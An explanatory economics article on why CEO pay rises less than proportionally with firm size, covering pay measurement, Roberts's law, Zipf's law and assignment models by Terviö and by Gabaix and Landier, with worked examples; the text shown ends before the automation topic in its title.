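# Why CEO pay rises with firm size, and what automating management does to it

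## CEO pay, firm size and how they are measured

The chief executive officer (CEO) is a company's most senior manager. A board of directors, which represents the shareholders, hires the CEO and sets the pay. American companies with publicly traded shares must disclose that pay every year in a proxy statement, the document they send to shareholders before the annual meeting. Economists studying this long record have repeatedly found that larger firms pay their CEOs more, though pay rises far less than in proportion to firm size.

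The largest listed companies pay their CEOs much more than smaller ones do. *S&P 500 CEO Compensation Growth Slows to Lowest Rate Since 2022* (Batish, 2026) reported median pay of $17.7 million for 2025 among 337 CEOs of companies in the Standard and Poor's 500 (S&P 500), an index of about 500 large American companies. The median employee in the same study received $89,744, and the median ratio of CEO pay to employee pay was 200 to 1. *2026 U.S. Proxy Season* (Mishra, 2026) put median CEO pay for 2025 at $17.5 million in the S&P 500 and at about $5.6 million in the rest of the Russell 3000, a broader index that includes small companies.

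Grouping firms by revenue makes it easier to see how CEO pay changes with firm size. *CEO and Executive Compensation Trends* (2025), a survey by the consultancy Gallagher, does this for pay at Russell 3000 companies in 2024. The table leaves out financial companies. Its last column divides the median pay in each band by a mid-band revenue (the geometric mean of the band's two ends).

| Annual revenue | Median CEO pay | Pay as a share of mid-band revenue |
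|---|---|---|
| $50–199 million | $2.5 million | 2.5% |
| $200–499 million | $4.3 million | 1.4% |
| $500–999 million | $5.2 million | 0.7% |
| $1–1.9 billion | $5.6 million | 0.4% |
| $2–4.9 billion | $8.4 million | 0.3% |
| $5–9.9 billion | $11.3 million | 0.16% |
| $10–19.9 billion | $12.9 million | 0.09% |
| $20 billion and over | $19.1 million | – |

Pay rises at every step, while its share of revenue falls by more than 95%. The exception is companies with revenue below $50 million, whose median pay was $3.6 million, more than in the next band up. Gallagher attributes this to young technology and life-science companies, which offer large stock awards because the risk of failure is high. Revenue is also a poor measure of such a company's size, since a drug developer can be worth a great deal before it has sold anything.

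### What counts as pay

Some published figures for CEO pay are more than twice as high as others for the same year. Most of the difference comes from choices about how to value shares, which average to use, and which firms to include.

Shares make up most of a CEO's pay. In 2025, the medians for CEOs were $1.3 million in salary, $2.7 million in cash bonuses and $10.9 million in stock awards, according to figures that Equilar, a pay-data firm, compiled for the Associated Press (2026). Stock awards give the CEO shares after a waiting period or once the firm has met certain targets. Some firms also grant options, which let the CEO buy shares later at the price on the day of the grant. Nobody knows on that day what either will eventually be worth.

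Grant-date pay counts such awards at their expected value when the board makes them. Companies report this value in their official "total compensation" figure. Tonello points out in *CEO and Executive Compensation Practices in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500* that this figure does not measure what executives finally take home. Realised pay counts what the CEO receives when shares vest (become the CEO's own) or when the CEO exercises options, so it depends on grants from earlier years and on what the share price has done since.

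The US Economic Policy Institute calculates both measures for the 350 largest US firms by sales. Its report *CEO-to-worker pay has skyrocketed over the last six decades* gives a partly projected average for 2024 of $17.0 million in grant-date pay and $23.0 million in realised pay. Realised pay can be higher or lower than grant-date pay. In 2021, after a long rise in share prices, realised pay was 408 times a typical worker's pay and grant-date pay was 273 times. In 2001, when share prices were falling, realised pay was 214 times a typical worker's pay and grant-date pay was 326 times. Grant-date pay is the better measure of what a firm will offer to get a particular manager, because it is the board's own estimate of what it is giving and excludes later luck on the stock market. Most of the economic research uses it.

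Grant-date pay measures the cost to shareholders, which can be more than the pay is worth to the executive. A CEO whose wealth and career both depend on one company cannot spread risk as an outside investor can. *Executive Compensation*, a survey by Edmans, Gabaix and Jenter (2017), cites calculations by Hall and Murphy in which such a CEO values a typical ten-year option at 40 to 60 per cent below its market value.

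A few very large awards can raise mean CEO pay while barely changing the median. Gioino (2026), in *Executive pay climbed again in 2025*, reports a median of $4.75 million and a mean of $8.96 million for about 3,700 heads of public companies, even after excluding Elon Musk of Tesla as an outlier. In trade-union figures reported by Burleigh (2026), in *Elon Musk’s $158 billion Tesla pay was 2.5 million times his workers’*, Musk's award alone raises the S&P 500 mean from $22.8 million to about $340 million. Edmans and colleagues advise using the median for questions about a typical CEO and the mean for questions about the total bill. The choice also affects trends. In the S&P 500, the mean fell between 2001 and 2014 while the median barely moved, which narrowed the gap between them from 67 per cent of the median to 19 per cent.

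Median CEO pay also depends heavily on which firms are counted. The median for about 3,700 public companies is $4.75 million, little more than a quarter of the $17.7 million for the S&P 500, because most of those companies are far smaller. Samples of only large firms differ much less, but still enough to cause confusion. Equilar's study with the Associated Press leaves out CEOs with less than two years in the job, so that sign-on bonuses do not distort the result. Equilar also tracks the 500 largest public companies by revenue, for which *CEO Pay Trends* (Chen, 2026) gives a 2025 median of $16.9 million, median employee pay of $79,648 and a pay ratio of 219 to 1. The year in a headline can also mislead, since Tonello's S&P 500 median of $16.5 million comes from filings made in 2025 but describes pay for 2024.

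### What counts as size

Measures of firm size include sales, earnings, number of employees, and market value. For banks and insurers, analysts often use total assets. These measures can rank the same companies quite differently, since a supermarket chain may have higher sales and more employees than a software company but lower profits.

In *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?*, Gabaix and Landier (2008) took the 1,000 highest-paid American CEOs in each year from 1992 to 2004 and tested which of three measures of firm size best predicted the next year's pay: market value (the firm's equity plus its debt), earnings before interest and taxes, or sales. Each predicted pay fairly well when used alone. With all three in the same regression, a one per cent higher market value went with 0.34 per cent higher pay, earnings added nothing, and sales had a slightly negative effect. Sampling only the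 best-paid CEOs leaves out firms that pay little for their size, which tends to flatten all the estimated slopes, but it is hard to see why this should favour market value in particular.

Market value is also the better measure in principle if a good CEO's decisions raise profits for many years, because it reflects the profits investors expect over the firm's whole future. Current earnings are preferable if the effect is gone after a year. Researchers therefore usually define firm size as the market value of equity plus debt, although in practice they often use the book value of debt.

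### Elasticity and Roberts's law

The size elasticity of pay is the percentage by which pay rises when firm size rises by one per cent. If the elasticity is the same at every size, pay follows the formula

w = k × S^κ

where w is pay, S is firm size, k is a constant and κ (kappa) is the elasticity. With κ equal to 1, pay would be a fixed share of firm size, and with κ equal to 0 it would not depend on size at all. Suppose κ is one third. A firm eight times as large as another then pays twice as much, because the cube root of eight is two. Per dollar of firm size, it pays a quarter as much. To pay ten times as much, a firm would have to be a thousand times as large.

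As a rough check, mid-band revenue in the revenue table rises about 142-fold from the $50–199 million band to the $10–19.9 billion band, while median pay rises about 5.1-fold. This implies an elasticity of pay with respect to revenue of 0.33.

Gabaix and Landier proposed calling the relation between CEO pay and firm size Roberts's law, after a 1956 study by David Roberts. In this law, pay is proportional to firm size raised to a power, and they gave one third as the typical exponent. They list confirmations from the 1970s to the 2000s, including work by Cosh, by Kostiuk, and by Joskow, Rose and Shepard. In 1988, Baker, Jensen and Murphy called the relation "the best documented empirical regularity regarding levels of executive compensation".

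The exponent is less settled than the law. Edmans and colleagues estimated it at about 0.45 for firms in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small companies, between 1992 and 2014. At that value, CEOs of firms eight times as large earn about 2.5 times as much. When they compared each CEO only with the same CEO in other years, the estimate dropped to 0.30, so part of the 0.45 must come from lasting differences between CEOs or between their firms. If market value is only a noisy measure of the kind of size that boards care about, the estimated exponent may also be too low.

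In the regressions by Edmans and colleagues, firm size, share-price volatility, industry and year together explain only about half of the variation in the logarithm of CEO pay. They stress that these are correlations. A CEO's decisions can change the size of the firm, and something else, such as good investment opportunities, can raise both size and pay. Roberts's law also compares firms in the same year, so it does not show what happens to pay when all firms grow together, as they have over the decades in which CEO pay rose steeply.

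### Zipf's law for firms

How much the elasticity matters in dollars depends on how far apart firms are in size, and they are extremely far apart. Human heights cluster around an average, and no adult is ten times as tall as another. Firm sizes follow something close to a power law, or Pareto distribution, in which the share of firms above a given size falls as a fixed power of that size. Ranked from the largest down, firm number n then has size

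S(n) = A / n^α

where A sets the overall scale and α (alpha) governs how quickly size falls with rank. Zipf's law is the special case in which α equals 1. The second-largest firm is half the size of the largest and the tenth is a tenth of its size. Equivalently, doubling the size threshold halves the number of firms above it.

Axtell (2001), in *U.S. Firm Sizes are Zipf Distributed*, tested Zipf's law on 1997 census data covering about 5.5 million American firms. The law predicts a straight line with a slope of −1 on a plot with logarithmic scales. Axtell found a slope of −1.008 with size measured by employees and −1.039 by revenue. The raw counts also fit the law, with about a third as many firms after each tripling of size. There were 4,909 firms with roughly 1,100 to 3,300 employees, 1,657 in the class three times as large, and 610 in the next. The fit is worse among tiny firms, which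 are fewer than the law predicts, but that hardly matters for a theory about the largest firms.

The next table compares recent market values with the sizes that Zipf's law would predict from the size of the 100th firm. The top five values are from AlphaSense's *Largest Companies by Market Cap in 2026* and the 100th is from TickerLeague's *Companies ranked by market capitalization*. They date from slightly different points in mid-2026 and count only equity, not debt. The last column applies Roberts's law to the Zipf sizes, with an elasticity of one third.

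| Rank | Size under Zipf's law | Actual market value | Implied CEO pay (rank 1 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12.8 trillion | $5.09 trillion (Nvidia) | 100 |
| 2 | $6.4 trillion | $4.55 trillion (Alphabet) | 79 |
| 3 | $4.3 trillion | $4.49 trillion (Apple) | 69 |
| 4 | $3.2 trillion | $3.69 trillion (Microsoft) | 63 |
| 5 | $2.6 trillion | $2.99 trillion (Amazon) | 58 |
| 100 | $128 billion | $128 billion | 22 |

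The third, fourth and fifth firms are close to the prediction, and the first two fall well short of it. Some misfit is expected at the very top, because chance has the largest effect where there are fewest firms. Pay varies much less than size. The hundredth firm is a hundredth the size of the first, but its CEO would still earn more than a fifth as much as the first firm's CEO.

Under an idealized Zipf's law, the mean firm size is infinite because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. In a real sample the mean is finite but depends heavily on the few largest firms. Gabaix and Landier therefore measure the general size of large firms by the size of a reference firm at a fixed rank, usually the 250th largest, which is the median of the top 500.

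None of this explains why boards pay more for similar work at larger firms, and it leaves open whether they would still do so if machines did part of the job. Running a company with $15 billion in revenue is recognisably the same kind of job as running one with $100 million, but it pays about five times as much.

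## How matching managers to firms sets pay

A good decision at the top of a large firm affects more capital than the same decision at a small one, so the large firm can afford to pay more for a good manager. Economists first worked out how this affects pay by studying entertainers, whose audiences differ in size much as firms do.

In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), Sherwin Rosen set out to explain why first-rank performers have very large incomes while second-rank performers earn far less, "even though most consumers would have difficulty detecting more than minor differences" between them (quoted in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Perfectly Competitive Superstars*).

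In Rosen's explanation, listeners will pay extra for a better singer because hearing several mediocre singers does not add up to hearing a great one. Economists call this imperfect substitution. A singer can also reach more listeners without more effort, since a recording takes the same work whether a thousand people buy it or ten million. Suppose each listener would pay $1 more for the better of two singers. That advantage is worth $1,000 a night in a hall with 1,000 seats and $10 million on a recording that sells ten million copies, even though the difference in talent is the same. This is the superstar effect, in which small differences in talent produce large differences in pay because the best person's work reaches more people or more capital.

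Top performers can reach far more customers now than in the days of the concert hall. In his lecture slides *Topics in Labor Economics II*, Terviö (2024) puts the singer Elizabeth Billington's income in 1801 at 300 times the median wage, and Taylor Swift's income from touring alone in 2023 at 4,000 times. The best performer still cannot take the whole market, because reaching more customers eventually becomes too costly.

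Economists disagree about how much of this depends on imperfect substitution. Perri (2014) argues in *Substitution and Superstars* that Rosen's model does not need it, since more talented people earn disproportionately more simply by producing more. The dispute hardly matters for CEOs, because a firm has only one top post and cannot fill it with two average managers instead of one good one.

### From audiences to firms

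A firm's capital is to its CEO what an audience is to a singer. But a popular singer can gain listeners without being limited to a fixed set of halls, whereas each firm already has a certain size when its board looks for a CEO, and each hires only one. Pay therefore depends on which manager goes to which firm. Economists describe markets like this, in which each job takes one person, with assignment models.

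Jan Tinbergen built early assignment models in the 1950s. The version that researchers later adapted to CEOs comes from Michael Sattinger's *Differential Rents and the Distribution of Earnings* (1979). In this model, as Heckman (2023) describes it in lecture notes on the paper, each firm owns some capital and employs exactly one worker, and all firms use the same technology. Output rises with the worker's skill and the firm's capital, so one can rank workers by skill and firms by capital.

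*The Difference That CEOs Make* (Terviö 2008) applied this to CEOs, building on an early version in Terviö's doctoral thesis, *Studies of Talent Markets* (2003). In its simplest form, the value a manager adds is T × S, where S is the firm's size and T is the manager's talent, meaning the share by which the market expects that manager to raise the firm's value. Strictly, S should cover only what the firm has apart from its manager, such as its brand or its place in a large market, because a good CEO also raises the firm's market value.

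The most valuable arrangement is sorting, which puts the best manager in the largest firm, the second best in the second largest, and so on. To see why, take two firms with sizes S₁ > S₂ and two managers with talents T₁ > T₂. Sorting yields S₁T₁ + S₂T₂, and the opposite arrangement yields S₁T₂ + S₂T₁. The difference is

(S₁ − S₂) × (T₁ − T₂)

which is positive because both brackets are positive. Any unsorted pair of firms could create more value by exchanging managers, and could split the gain.

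For sorting to last, pay must leave every firm content with its own CEO. Each board must prefer its CEO, at that CEO's pay, to any other CEO at theirs. With 1,000 firms this makes 999,000 comparisons, but Autor (2026), in *Superstars and Mediocrities*, shows that nearly all of them are redundant. If no firm wants to trade its CEO for a neighbour in the ranking, no firm wants one from further away either. When firms and managers lie very close together in the ranking, the comparisons between neighbours reduce to one equation:

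w′(n) = S(n) × T′(n)

Here n is the rank, counted from the top, and w′ and T′ are the changes in pay and talent from one rank to the next. The extra pay for the next better manager equals the extra talent times the size of the firm at that rank. Gabaix and Landier call this a classic assignment equation and credit Terviö with first using it for CEOs. (They later solved it for particular distributions of size and talent.)

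The equation gives only the steps in pay from one rank to the next. A CEO's pay equals the least talented CEO's pay plus every step from there to the CEO's own rank. The least talented CEO's pay depends on what that person could earn in another line of work.

### Three firms and three CEOs

Suppose three firms are worth $100 billion, $50 billion and $25 billion, and three CEOs, A, B and C, would add 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 per cent to the value of any firm they ran. The table shows how much value each CEO would add at each firm.

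| | $100 billion firm | $50 billion firm | $25 billion firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.03%) | $30 million | $15 million | $7.5 million |
| B (0.02%) | $20 million | $10 million | $5 million |
| C (0.01%) | $10 million | $5 million | $2.5 million |

Sorting puts A in the largest firm, B in the middle one and C in the smallest, for a total of $42.5 million. The reverse order would yield $27.5 million.

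C earns $5 million, the same as in the best job outside this market. That is more than the $2.5 million in the table, but paying it does not leave the smallest firm worse off, because the percentages measure what each CEO adds compared with a stand-in, and a firm with nobody in charge would lose far more. Only the differences between CEOs affect how much pay rises from one CEO to the next.

The talent gap (the difference in talent between neighbours in the ranking) is 0.01 percentage points between B and C. That gap is worth $5 million to the middle firm and C earns $5 million, so the firm will pay B up to $10 million before it prefers C. The gap is worth $2.5 million to the smallest firm, so it would hire B away if B earned less than $7.5 million. B's pay must therefore be between $7.5 million and $10 million.

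The same reasoning applies one rank up. A's advantage over B is worth $10 million to the largest firm and $5 million to the middle one, so A must earn between $5 million and $10 million more than B. Adding this to B's range puts A's pay between $12.5 million and $20 million. A could therefore earn twice as much as B with only one and a half times the talent.

Where pay falls within these ranges depends on bargaining, and the ranges narrow as more firms and managers enter the market. Adding a firm of $75 billion and one of $37.5 billion, with managers whose talent is halfway between that of their neighbours, shrinks A's range to $14.4–18.1 million, half its former width. Each step between neighbouring firms adds uncertainty equal to the talent gap times the difference in firm size. The new firms halve both, which cuts the uncertainty per step to a quarter, but they also double the number of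 steps, so the total halves. As firms and managers fill the gaps completely, forming what economists call a continuum, A's pay settles at $16.25 million and B's at $8.75 million. Real markets have a finite number of firms, so some room for bargaining remains, but Terviö calculated that it was too small to matter among the 1,000 largest American companies.

The next table shows how the ranges respond when firms grow or a manager improves. All figures are in millions of dollars.

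| Change | C | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 7.5–10 | 12.5–20 |
| Every firm doubles in size | 5 | 10–15 | 20–35 |
| Every firm doubles, and so does C's outside pay | 10 | 15–20 | 25–40 |
| Only the largest firm doubles | 5 | 7.5–10 | 12.5–30 |
| The middle firm grows to $90 billion | 5 | 7.5–14 | 16.5–24 |
| B's talent rises to 0.029% | 5 | 9.75–14.5 | 10.25–15.5 |

When every firm doubles in size, every step in pay doubles. If C's outside pay also doubles, everyone's total pay doubles. This holds for any number of firms. Terviö calls it the scaling lemma in 2007 slides for the same paper.

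Doubling only the largest firm has a much weaker effect on A's pay. That firm could now afford to pay A up to $30 million, but no rival forces it to. The middle firm is still the next bidder and would pay no more than before, so the bottom of A's range stays at $12.5 million. With a continuum of firms and managers, A's pay would not rise at all. Autor explains that when one side of the market has a jump in its ranking and the other does not, the side with the jump keeps all the surplus. In this case, the largest firm has jumped ahead of the next largest while A is still only slightly better than the next manager, so the gain goes to shareholders.

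Manager A benefits when a rival firm grows, even if A's own firm has not grown and A has not improved. When the middle firm reaches $90 billion, it will pay almost as much for A's extra talent as the largest firm will, so the bottom of A's pay range rises by $4 million.

### What a CEO's pay measures

In the last row of the table, A's pay falls because B gets better. A is as talented as before and runs the same firm, but B is now a close substitute. As long as the ranking stays the same, a CEO's pay in this model depends only on the firms and managers at or below the CEO's own rank. This is because the offer that sets a CEO's pay comes from the firm just below, and that firm's offer depends on how good its own CEO is and how much it pays that CEO.

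Textbooks usually explain pay by the marginal product of labour, the extra output from a little more labour. Terviö points out that this does not work for talent, because nobody can transfer a little ability from one manager to another. A manager who improved might also overtake someone else and move to a larger firm. In practice, a whole person enters or leaves the market, and everyone else moves to a new place.

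If A leaves, B moves up to the largest firm, which loses $10 million of value, and C moves to the middle firm, which loses $5 million. The smallest firm hires someone as good as C from outside, who gives up work worth $5 million. The total loss is $20 million, the top of A's range. If an exact copy of A arrives instead, the copy takes the middle firm, which gains $5 million, and B takes the smallest, which gains $2.5 million. C leaves for an outside job worth $5 million. The total gain is $12.5 million, the bottom of A's range. With a continuum of managers and firms, the gain from adding one manager like A equals the loss from removing one, and A's pay equals both.

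So a CEO who is paid what the model predicts earns what the economy would lose if that person left. Adding these amounts up across CEOs would understate the loss from removing many of them at once, because fewer good managers would be left to move up. If managers like C replaced both A and B, the firms would lose $25 million, but A and B together earn at most $20 million more than two managers like C would.

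Terviö's 2008 paper attributes most of the variation in CEO pay to differences between firms and only a little to differences between managers, so high pay need not be a sign of rare ability.

### How well the premises hold

The derivation assumes that all firms rank managers in the same order. Managers can still have different strengths, since two people who are good at different things can be worth the same to every firm. But evidence on executives makes a single ranking look doubtful. In *Are CEOs Different?*, Kaplan and Sorensen studied over 2,600 assessments of candidates for top jobs and reduced thirty characteristics to four factors. One was general ability, which fits the model. The other three contrasted execution with interpersonal skill, charisma with analysis, and strategic with managerial strengths. Boards could reasonably disagree about which of these strengths they need.

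A study of how CEOs spend their time is harder still to reconcile with a single ranking of CEOs. In *CEO Behavior and Firm Performance*, Bandiera, Prat and colleagues (2020) followed 1,114 CEOs of manufacturing firms in Brazil, France, Germany, India, the United Kingdom and the United States. The researchers telephoned each CEO or the CEO's assistant daily for a week and recorded every activity longer than 15 minutes. A machine learning algorithm then found two patterns of activities that tended to go together. CEOs labelled "managers" visited plants and met production staff or suppliers one at a time. "Leaders" spent more time with other top executives, in meetings that brought several people and departments together. Most CEOs fell in between.

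Among firms with the same labour and capital, those whose CEOs were one standard deviation closer to the leader type had 7 per cent higher sales. Successful firms might need or attract that sort of CEO, so the researchers also looked at 200 firms with data from before and after the CEO's appointment. Firms that hired leaders had not been growing more productive beforehand, and the improvement appeared only about three years into the new CEO's term. This makes it less likely that the CEOs were adapting to firms that were already doing well, though boards that foresaw the improvement could have hired leaders because of it.

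Bandiera and colleagues tested whether leaders were better for every firm, which would make their result fit the assignment model. In their own matching model, a firm may need either type and cannot tell perfectly which type an applicant is. The data fitted best when some firms needed managers and others needed leaders, so firms would not all rank the same CEO highest. Most firms run by managers were as productive as those run by leaders, but there were too many managers for the firms that needed one, and 17 per cent of all firms ended up with the wrong type.

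It is less clear how much this weakens the theory of pay at the largest firms. The median firm in the sample had 300 employees and sales of $35 million, and families owned 57 per cent of the firms. Mismatch affected 36 per cent of firms in the lower-income countries but only 5 per cent in the richer ones. Leaders were also more common at larger and listed firms. Nearly all very large companies may want a leader and roughly agree on who the best leaders are, but the diaries don't show whether this is true. Where firms do need different types of CEO, the market has a separate ranking for each type. A CEO's pay then depends on how scarce the right type is, and there is more room for bargaining because each CEO has fewer close substitutes.

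Managers may also rank firms differently. In *Job Amenities in the Market for CEOs*, Dupuy, Kennes and Lyng (2023) estimate how CEOs and firms trade salary for the qualities they prefer in each other. When a CEO accepts less money to run an attractive firm, the salary understates the CEO's value to that firm.

Sorting requires only that a better manager adds more dollars at a larger firm, which is a weaker assumption than that talent and size multiply. Gabaix and Landier allow for large firms being harder to change by letting a CEO's impact grow with S^γ, where γ (gamma) can be less than 1. If γ were one half, a given talent gap would be worth only twice as much at a firm four times as large. The best managers would still run the largest firms, but pay would rise less steeply with size. If γ were 0, the gap would be worth the same at every firm, and large firms would have no reason to outbid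 small ones. Baker and Hall, cited in Terviö's thesis, provide some indirect evidence for a value between 0 and 1. They estimated that the productivity of a CEO's effort rises by about 0.4 per cent when firm size rises by one per cent, though talent may scale differently from effort.

Total output can even be highest when the best managers run the weakest firms. In an example from Terviö's slides, a firm loses a fraction 1/(ab) of its potential output, where a is its manager's quality and b is its own. If there are two managers with qualities 1 and 2, and two firms with the same qualities, pairing best with best and worst with worst yields a total of 0.75 of one firm's potential, while crossing them yields 1. A sound firm loses little even under a poor manager, so the good manager helps more in the weak firm. A turnaround specialist's job may well be like this. Pay data may not be enough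 to tell which case applies, because, as Eeckhout and Kircher argue, wages alone make it virtually impossible to tell whether good workers go to good firms or bad ones. For CEOs, data on firm size help, but higher pay at larger firms still does not prove that their CEOs are better.

The premise of one top post per firm assumes both that a manager can run only one firm and that one person runs each firm. Gabaix and Landier build in the first assumption by letting a manager improve only one line of production at a time. Without it, A could run all three firms and B and C would have no work. It seems realistic for human managers, whose attention is scarce. The second assumption is less convincing, since CEOs do not run firms alone. Matveyev (2014), in *Sorting in the U.S. Corporate Executive Labor Market*, used education and pay data on 10,517 executives and found that better managers tend to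 work alongside better managers. Some of what looks like a CEO's talent may therefore belong to the team, and would stay behind if the CEO moved.

Finally, boards must be able to judge talent, and their judgments must roughly agree. The judgments do not have to be correct, because Gabaix and Landier define talent as what the market expects from a manager's track record. A CEO who later disappoints is therefore no evidence against the model. But boards seem to know only a few candidates well. Jenter and Cziraki found in *The Market for CEOs* that more than 80 per cent of new CEOs at large listed American firms were current or former employees or board members of the firm that appointed them. Boards already knew more than 90 per cent if executives whom directors had worked with elsewhere are included. Boards may not learn much from the résumés of candidates they do not know, since Bandiera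 and colleagues found that education and experience abroad only partly predicted how a CEO behaved.

Firms hired away another firm's CEO in only 3 per cent of the cases that Jenter and Cziraki studied. The model is consistent with low mobility, because in it nobody moves until opinions of a manager or the prospects of a firm change. But Chollete and Merkurieva (2022) conclude that CEOs move less than they would in a market without obstacles. They estimate that the difficulty of finding a match lowers welfare by 40 per cent compared with such a market.

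The shortage of managers with a known record may be partly a result of how firms hire. Terviö (2009), in *Superstars and mediocrities*, considers jobs in which talent shows only once someone is doing the work, where competitors can see it too. A firm that tries out a novice bears the cost if the novice fails. If the novice turns out to be excellent, rivals bid up the pay and the firm gains little from its discovery. Firms therefore prefer people whose records are slightly above average to novices who might prove much better. Too few novices get a chance, so the few people with proven talent earn more than they otherwise would. The wage equation can still hold in such a market, but some of the talent gaps in it arise because firms don't try out enough novices.

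## Why pay follows the size of all large firms

The assignment equation gives the step in pay from one CEO to the next. Calculating a CEO's actual pay from those steps requires the talent gap at every rank, which nobody can observe. Terviö inferred the gaps from data on pay and firm size. Gabaix and Landier instead used a statistical result about the top end of almost any distribution to derive a formula for pay without measuring talent. In their formula, a CEO's pay depends on the size of the CEO's own firm, but more strongly on the size of large firms in general.

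### Building the formula

A firm of size S that hires a manager of talent T gains value of

C × S^γ × T

where γ (gamma) sets how fast a manager's impact grows with the size of the firm, and C sets how much talent matters at every firm. The example with three firms had both equal to 1, so talent was simply a share of the firm's value. Keeping C separate makes it possible to describe a change in the job. If every CEO's decisions came to matter twice as much, C would double although no manager had become more able.

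The assignment equation then becomes

w′(n) = C × S(n)^γ × T′(n)

Firm sizes follow the power law S(n) = A / n^α, with the scale A and the exponent α as before. For the talent gaps, Gabaix and Landier use another power law:

T′(n) = −B × n^(β−1)

B sets the overall width of the gaps, and β (beta) sets how they change from rank to rank. The minus sign is there because talent falls as the rank number rises. If β is less than 1, the gaps widen towards the top.

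This form comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods. If talent has a ceiling, the 100th-best manager is closer to it than the 1,000th-best, and the 10th-best is closer still. In most distributions, each of these tenfold steps in rank shrinks the remaining distance by about the same factor. If talent has no ceiling, each step typically adds about the same amount of talent or multiplies talent by about the same factor. In all these cases, the talent gap between managers of adjacent rank changes by a constant factor whenever rank changes tenfold, as a power of n does. Distributions differ much more in the middle, but managers there do not compete for the top jobs.

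The result covers nearly all the distributions that economists use, including the uniform, lognormal, Pareto and normal distributions. It is exact for some distributions, but for the normal it is an approximation whose error changes slowly. Between the best manager in a million and the thousandth best, the true gaps differ from the rule by a factor of only about 1.5. Gabaix and Landier acknowledge that their argument for this form is theoretical, and they leave open whether the CEOs of the top 1,000 firms are far enough from the middle of the distribution for it to apply.

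Adding up the steps in pay (which mathematicians call integrating), starting from the least talented CEO, who earns w(N), gives

w(n) = w(N) + [A^γ × B × C / (αγ − β)] × [n^−(αγ−β) − N^−(αγ−β)]

where N is the number of firms. Among the largest firms, n is tiny compared with N. If αγ is greater than β, the two terms that depend on N become small next to the rest, which leaves

w(n) = [A^γ × B × C / (αγ − β)] × n^−(αγ−β)

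If αγ were less than β, pay would level off among the largest firms, contrary to Roberts's law.

Dropping those terms makes the formula somewhat less accurate. With the exponents Gabaix and Landier choose, the term N^−(αγ−β) is about 6 per cent of the simplified pay figure for the 250th firm in a market of a million firms, and about 29 per cent in a market of 10,000. The least talented CEO's pay offsets part of this. The simplified formula is therefore most accurate for very large firms in a very large market.

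The last step replaces rank with size. When sizes follow a power law, a firm's size relative to the reference firm reveals its rank, so n and A both drop out of the equation. The result is the dual scaling equation:

w = D × S(reference)^(β/α) × S(own)^(γ−β/α)

Here D equals B × C × n*^β / (αγ − β), where n* is the rank of the reference firm, usually 250. D is the same for every firm, and it rises if talent comes to matter more (a higher C) or the gaps between managers widen (a higher B).

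### Where the numbers come from

Data on firms alone are enough to estimate α. For each year from 1978 to 2004, Gabaix and Landier fitted a power law to the market values of the 500 largest American firms. Their two methods gave average values of 0.87 and 1.10 for α, and they use 1, which is Zipf's law. *Power Laws in Economics* (Gabaix, 2016) explains why α might be close to 1. If firms of all sizes have the same average growth rate and the same variability of growth, and something stops them from shrinking below a minimum size, their sizes settle into a power law. For a given total size of the economy, α approaches 1 as that minimum becomes very small. *Zipf's law in the distribution of Brazilian firm size* (2024) cites evidence for the law from 44 countries but notes that a lognormal distribution sometimes fits better. An error in α would matter little as long as sizes follow some power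 law, because the exponents in the pay formula contain α only in the ratio β/α, which Gabaix and Landier fit to pay data.

They estimate γ from changes over time. If all large firms grow by a factor λ (lambda) and nothing else changes, the formula implies that pay grows by λ^γ. Using growth in pay and firm size between 1970 and 2003, they estimate γ at 1.17 with one index of executive pay and 0.85 with another. They settle on 1, which is also economists' usual starting assumption. When γ is 1, a given manager adds the same percentage to a firm's value whatever the firm's size.

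Nobody has measured β directly. Edmans and colleagues explain that there is no clear value to expect in advance, so Gabaix and Landier chose β = 2/3 to make the exponent on own firm size, γ − β/α, equal to one third. The theory therefore predicts that pay follows a power of firm size, as in Roberts's law, but it does not predict that the exponent is one third.

The next table shows what different values of β would mean, with α and γ both equal to 1.

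| How talent is spread near the top | β | Pay at a firm eight times as large |
|---|---|---|
| No ceiling, with a fat tail (a Pareto distribution with exponent 3) | −1/3 | 16 times |
| Bell curve or exponential distribution | 0 | about 8 times |
| A ceiling, with the density of managers falling to zero in a straight line | 1/2 | 2.8 times |
| A ceiling, with density falling as the square root of the distance to it | 2/3 | 2 times |
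| A ceiling, with managers spread evenly right up to it | 1 | only slightly more |

If talent followed a bell curve, pay would be roughly proportional to firm size, which is far from the observed pattern. Yet simple theories of hiring imply a bell curve. Gabaix and Landier point out that if boards judge managers from noisy signals that follow a bell curve, the boards' estimates of talent follow one too, and β is 0. They had no explanation of how boards discover talent that would give a β of 2/3.

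In Gabaix and Landier's formula, a lower β makes pay rise more steeply with firm size. Yet they suggest that in a society that regards people as similar in talent, perhaps Japan, β would be lower and pay would rise less with size. β is easy to confuse with B. If people believe that all the gaps in talent are narrower, B is lower, and every CEO earns less by the same proportion. Pay would rise less steeply with size only if the gaps were more even from rank to rank, which means a higher β.

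B and C cannot be estimated separately from pay data, because large talent gaps that matter little have the same effect on pay as small gaps that matter a lot. Gabaix and Landier calculate their product from 2004 figures. The reference firm was worth $25 billion that year, and they put the matching CEO's pay at $8.3 million (both in 2000 dollars). B × C comes to 2.8 millionths, which implies that the difference in pay between neighbouring ranks is about $11,000 around rank 250 and about $810,000 around rank 10. The difference is larger at rank 10 because the talent gap there is nearly three times as wide and the firm is 25 times as large.

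### When one firm is larger and when all firms are

With these values the dual scaling equation becomes

w = D × S(reference)^(2/3) × S(own)^(1/3)

The table applies it to the 2004 figures and then to a market in which every firm is eight times as large.

| | Firm sizes in 2004 | Every firm eight times as large |
|---|---|---|
| 250th firm | worth $25 billion, pays $8.3 million | worth $200 billion, pays $67 million |
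| 31st firm | worth $200 billion, pays $17 million | worth $1.6 trillion, pays $133 million |

Within each column, the firm eight times as large pays twice as much. At each rank, pay is eight times as high in the second column as in the first. A $200 billion firm appears in both columns, and it pays four times as much in the second market even though its CEO there is less talented, ranked 250th instead of 31st.

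Competing bids explain both results. In 2004, the CEO of the $200 billion firm earns as much as the CEO of the $25 billion firm plus all the steps in pay between them. The firms ranked between the two set the size of those steps, and most are worth much less than $200 billion. The $200 billion firm could afford to pay eight times as much as the $25 billion firm for the same difference in talent, but it only has to match what the firms just below it would offer.

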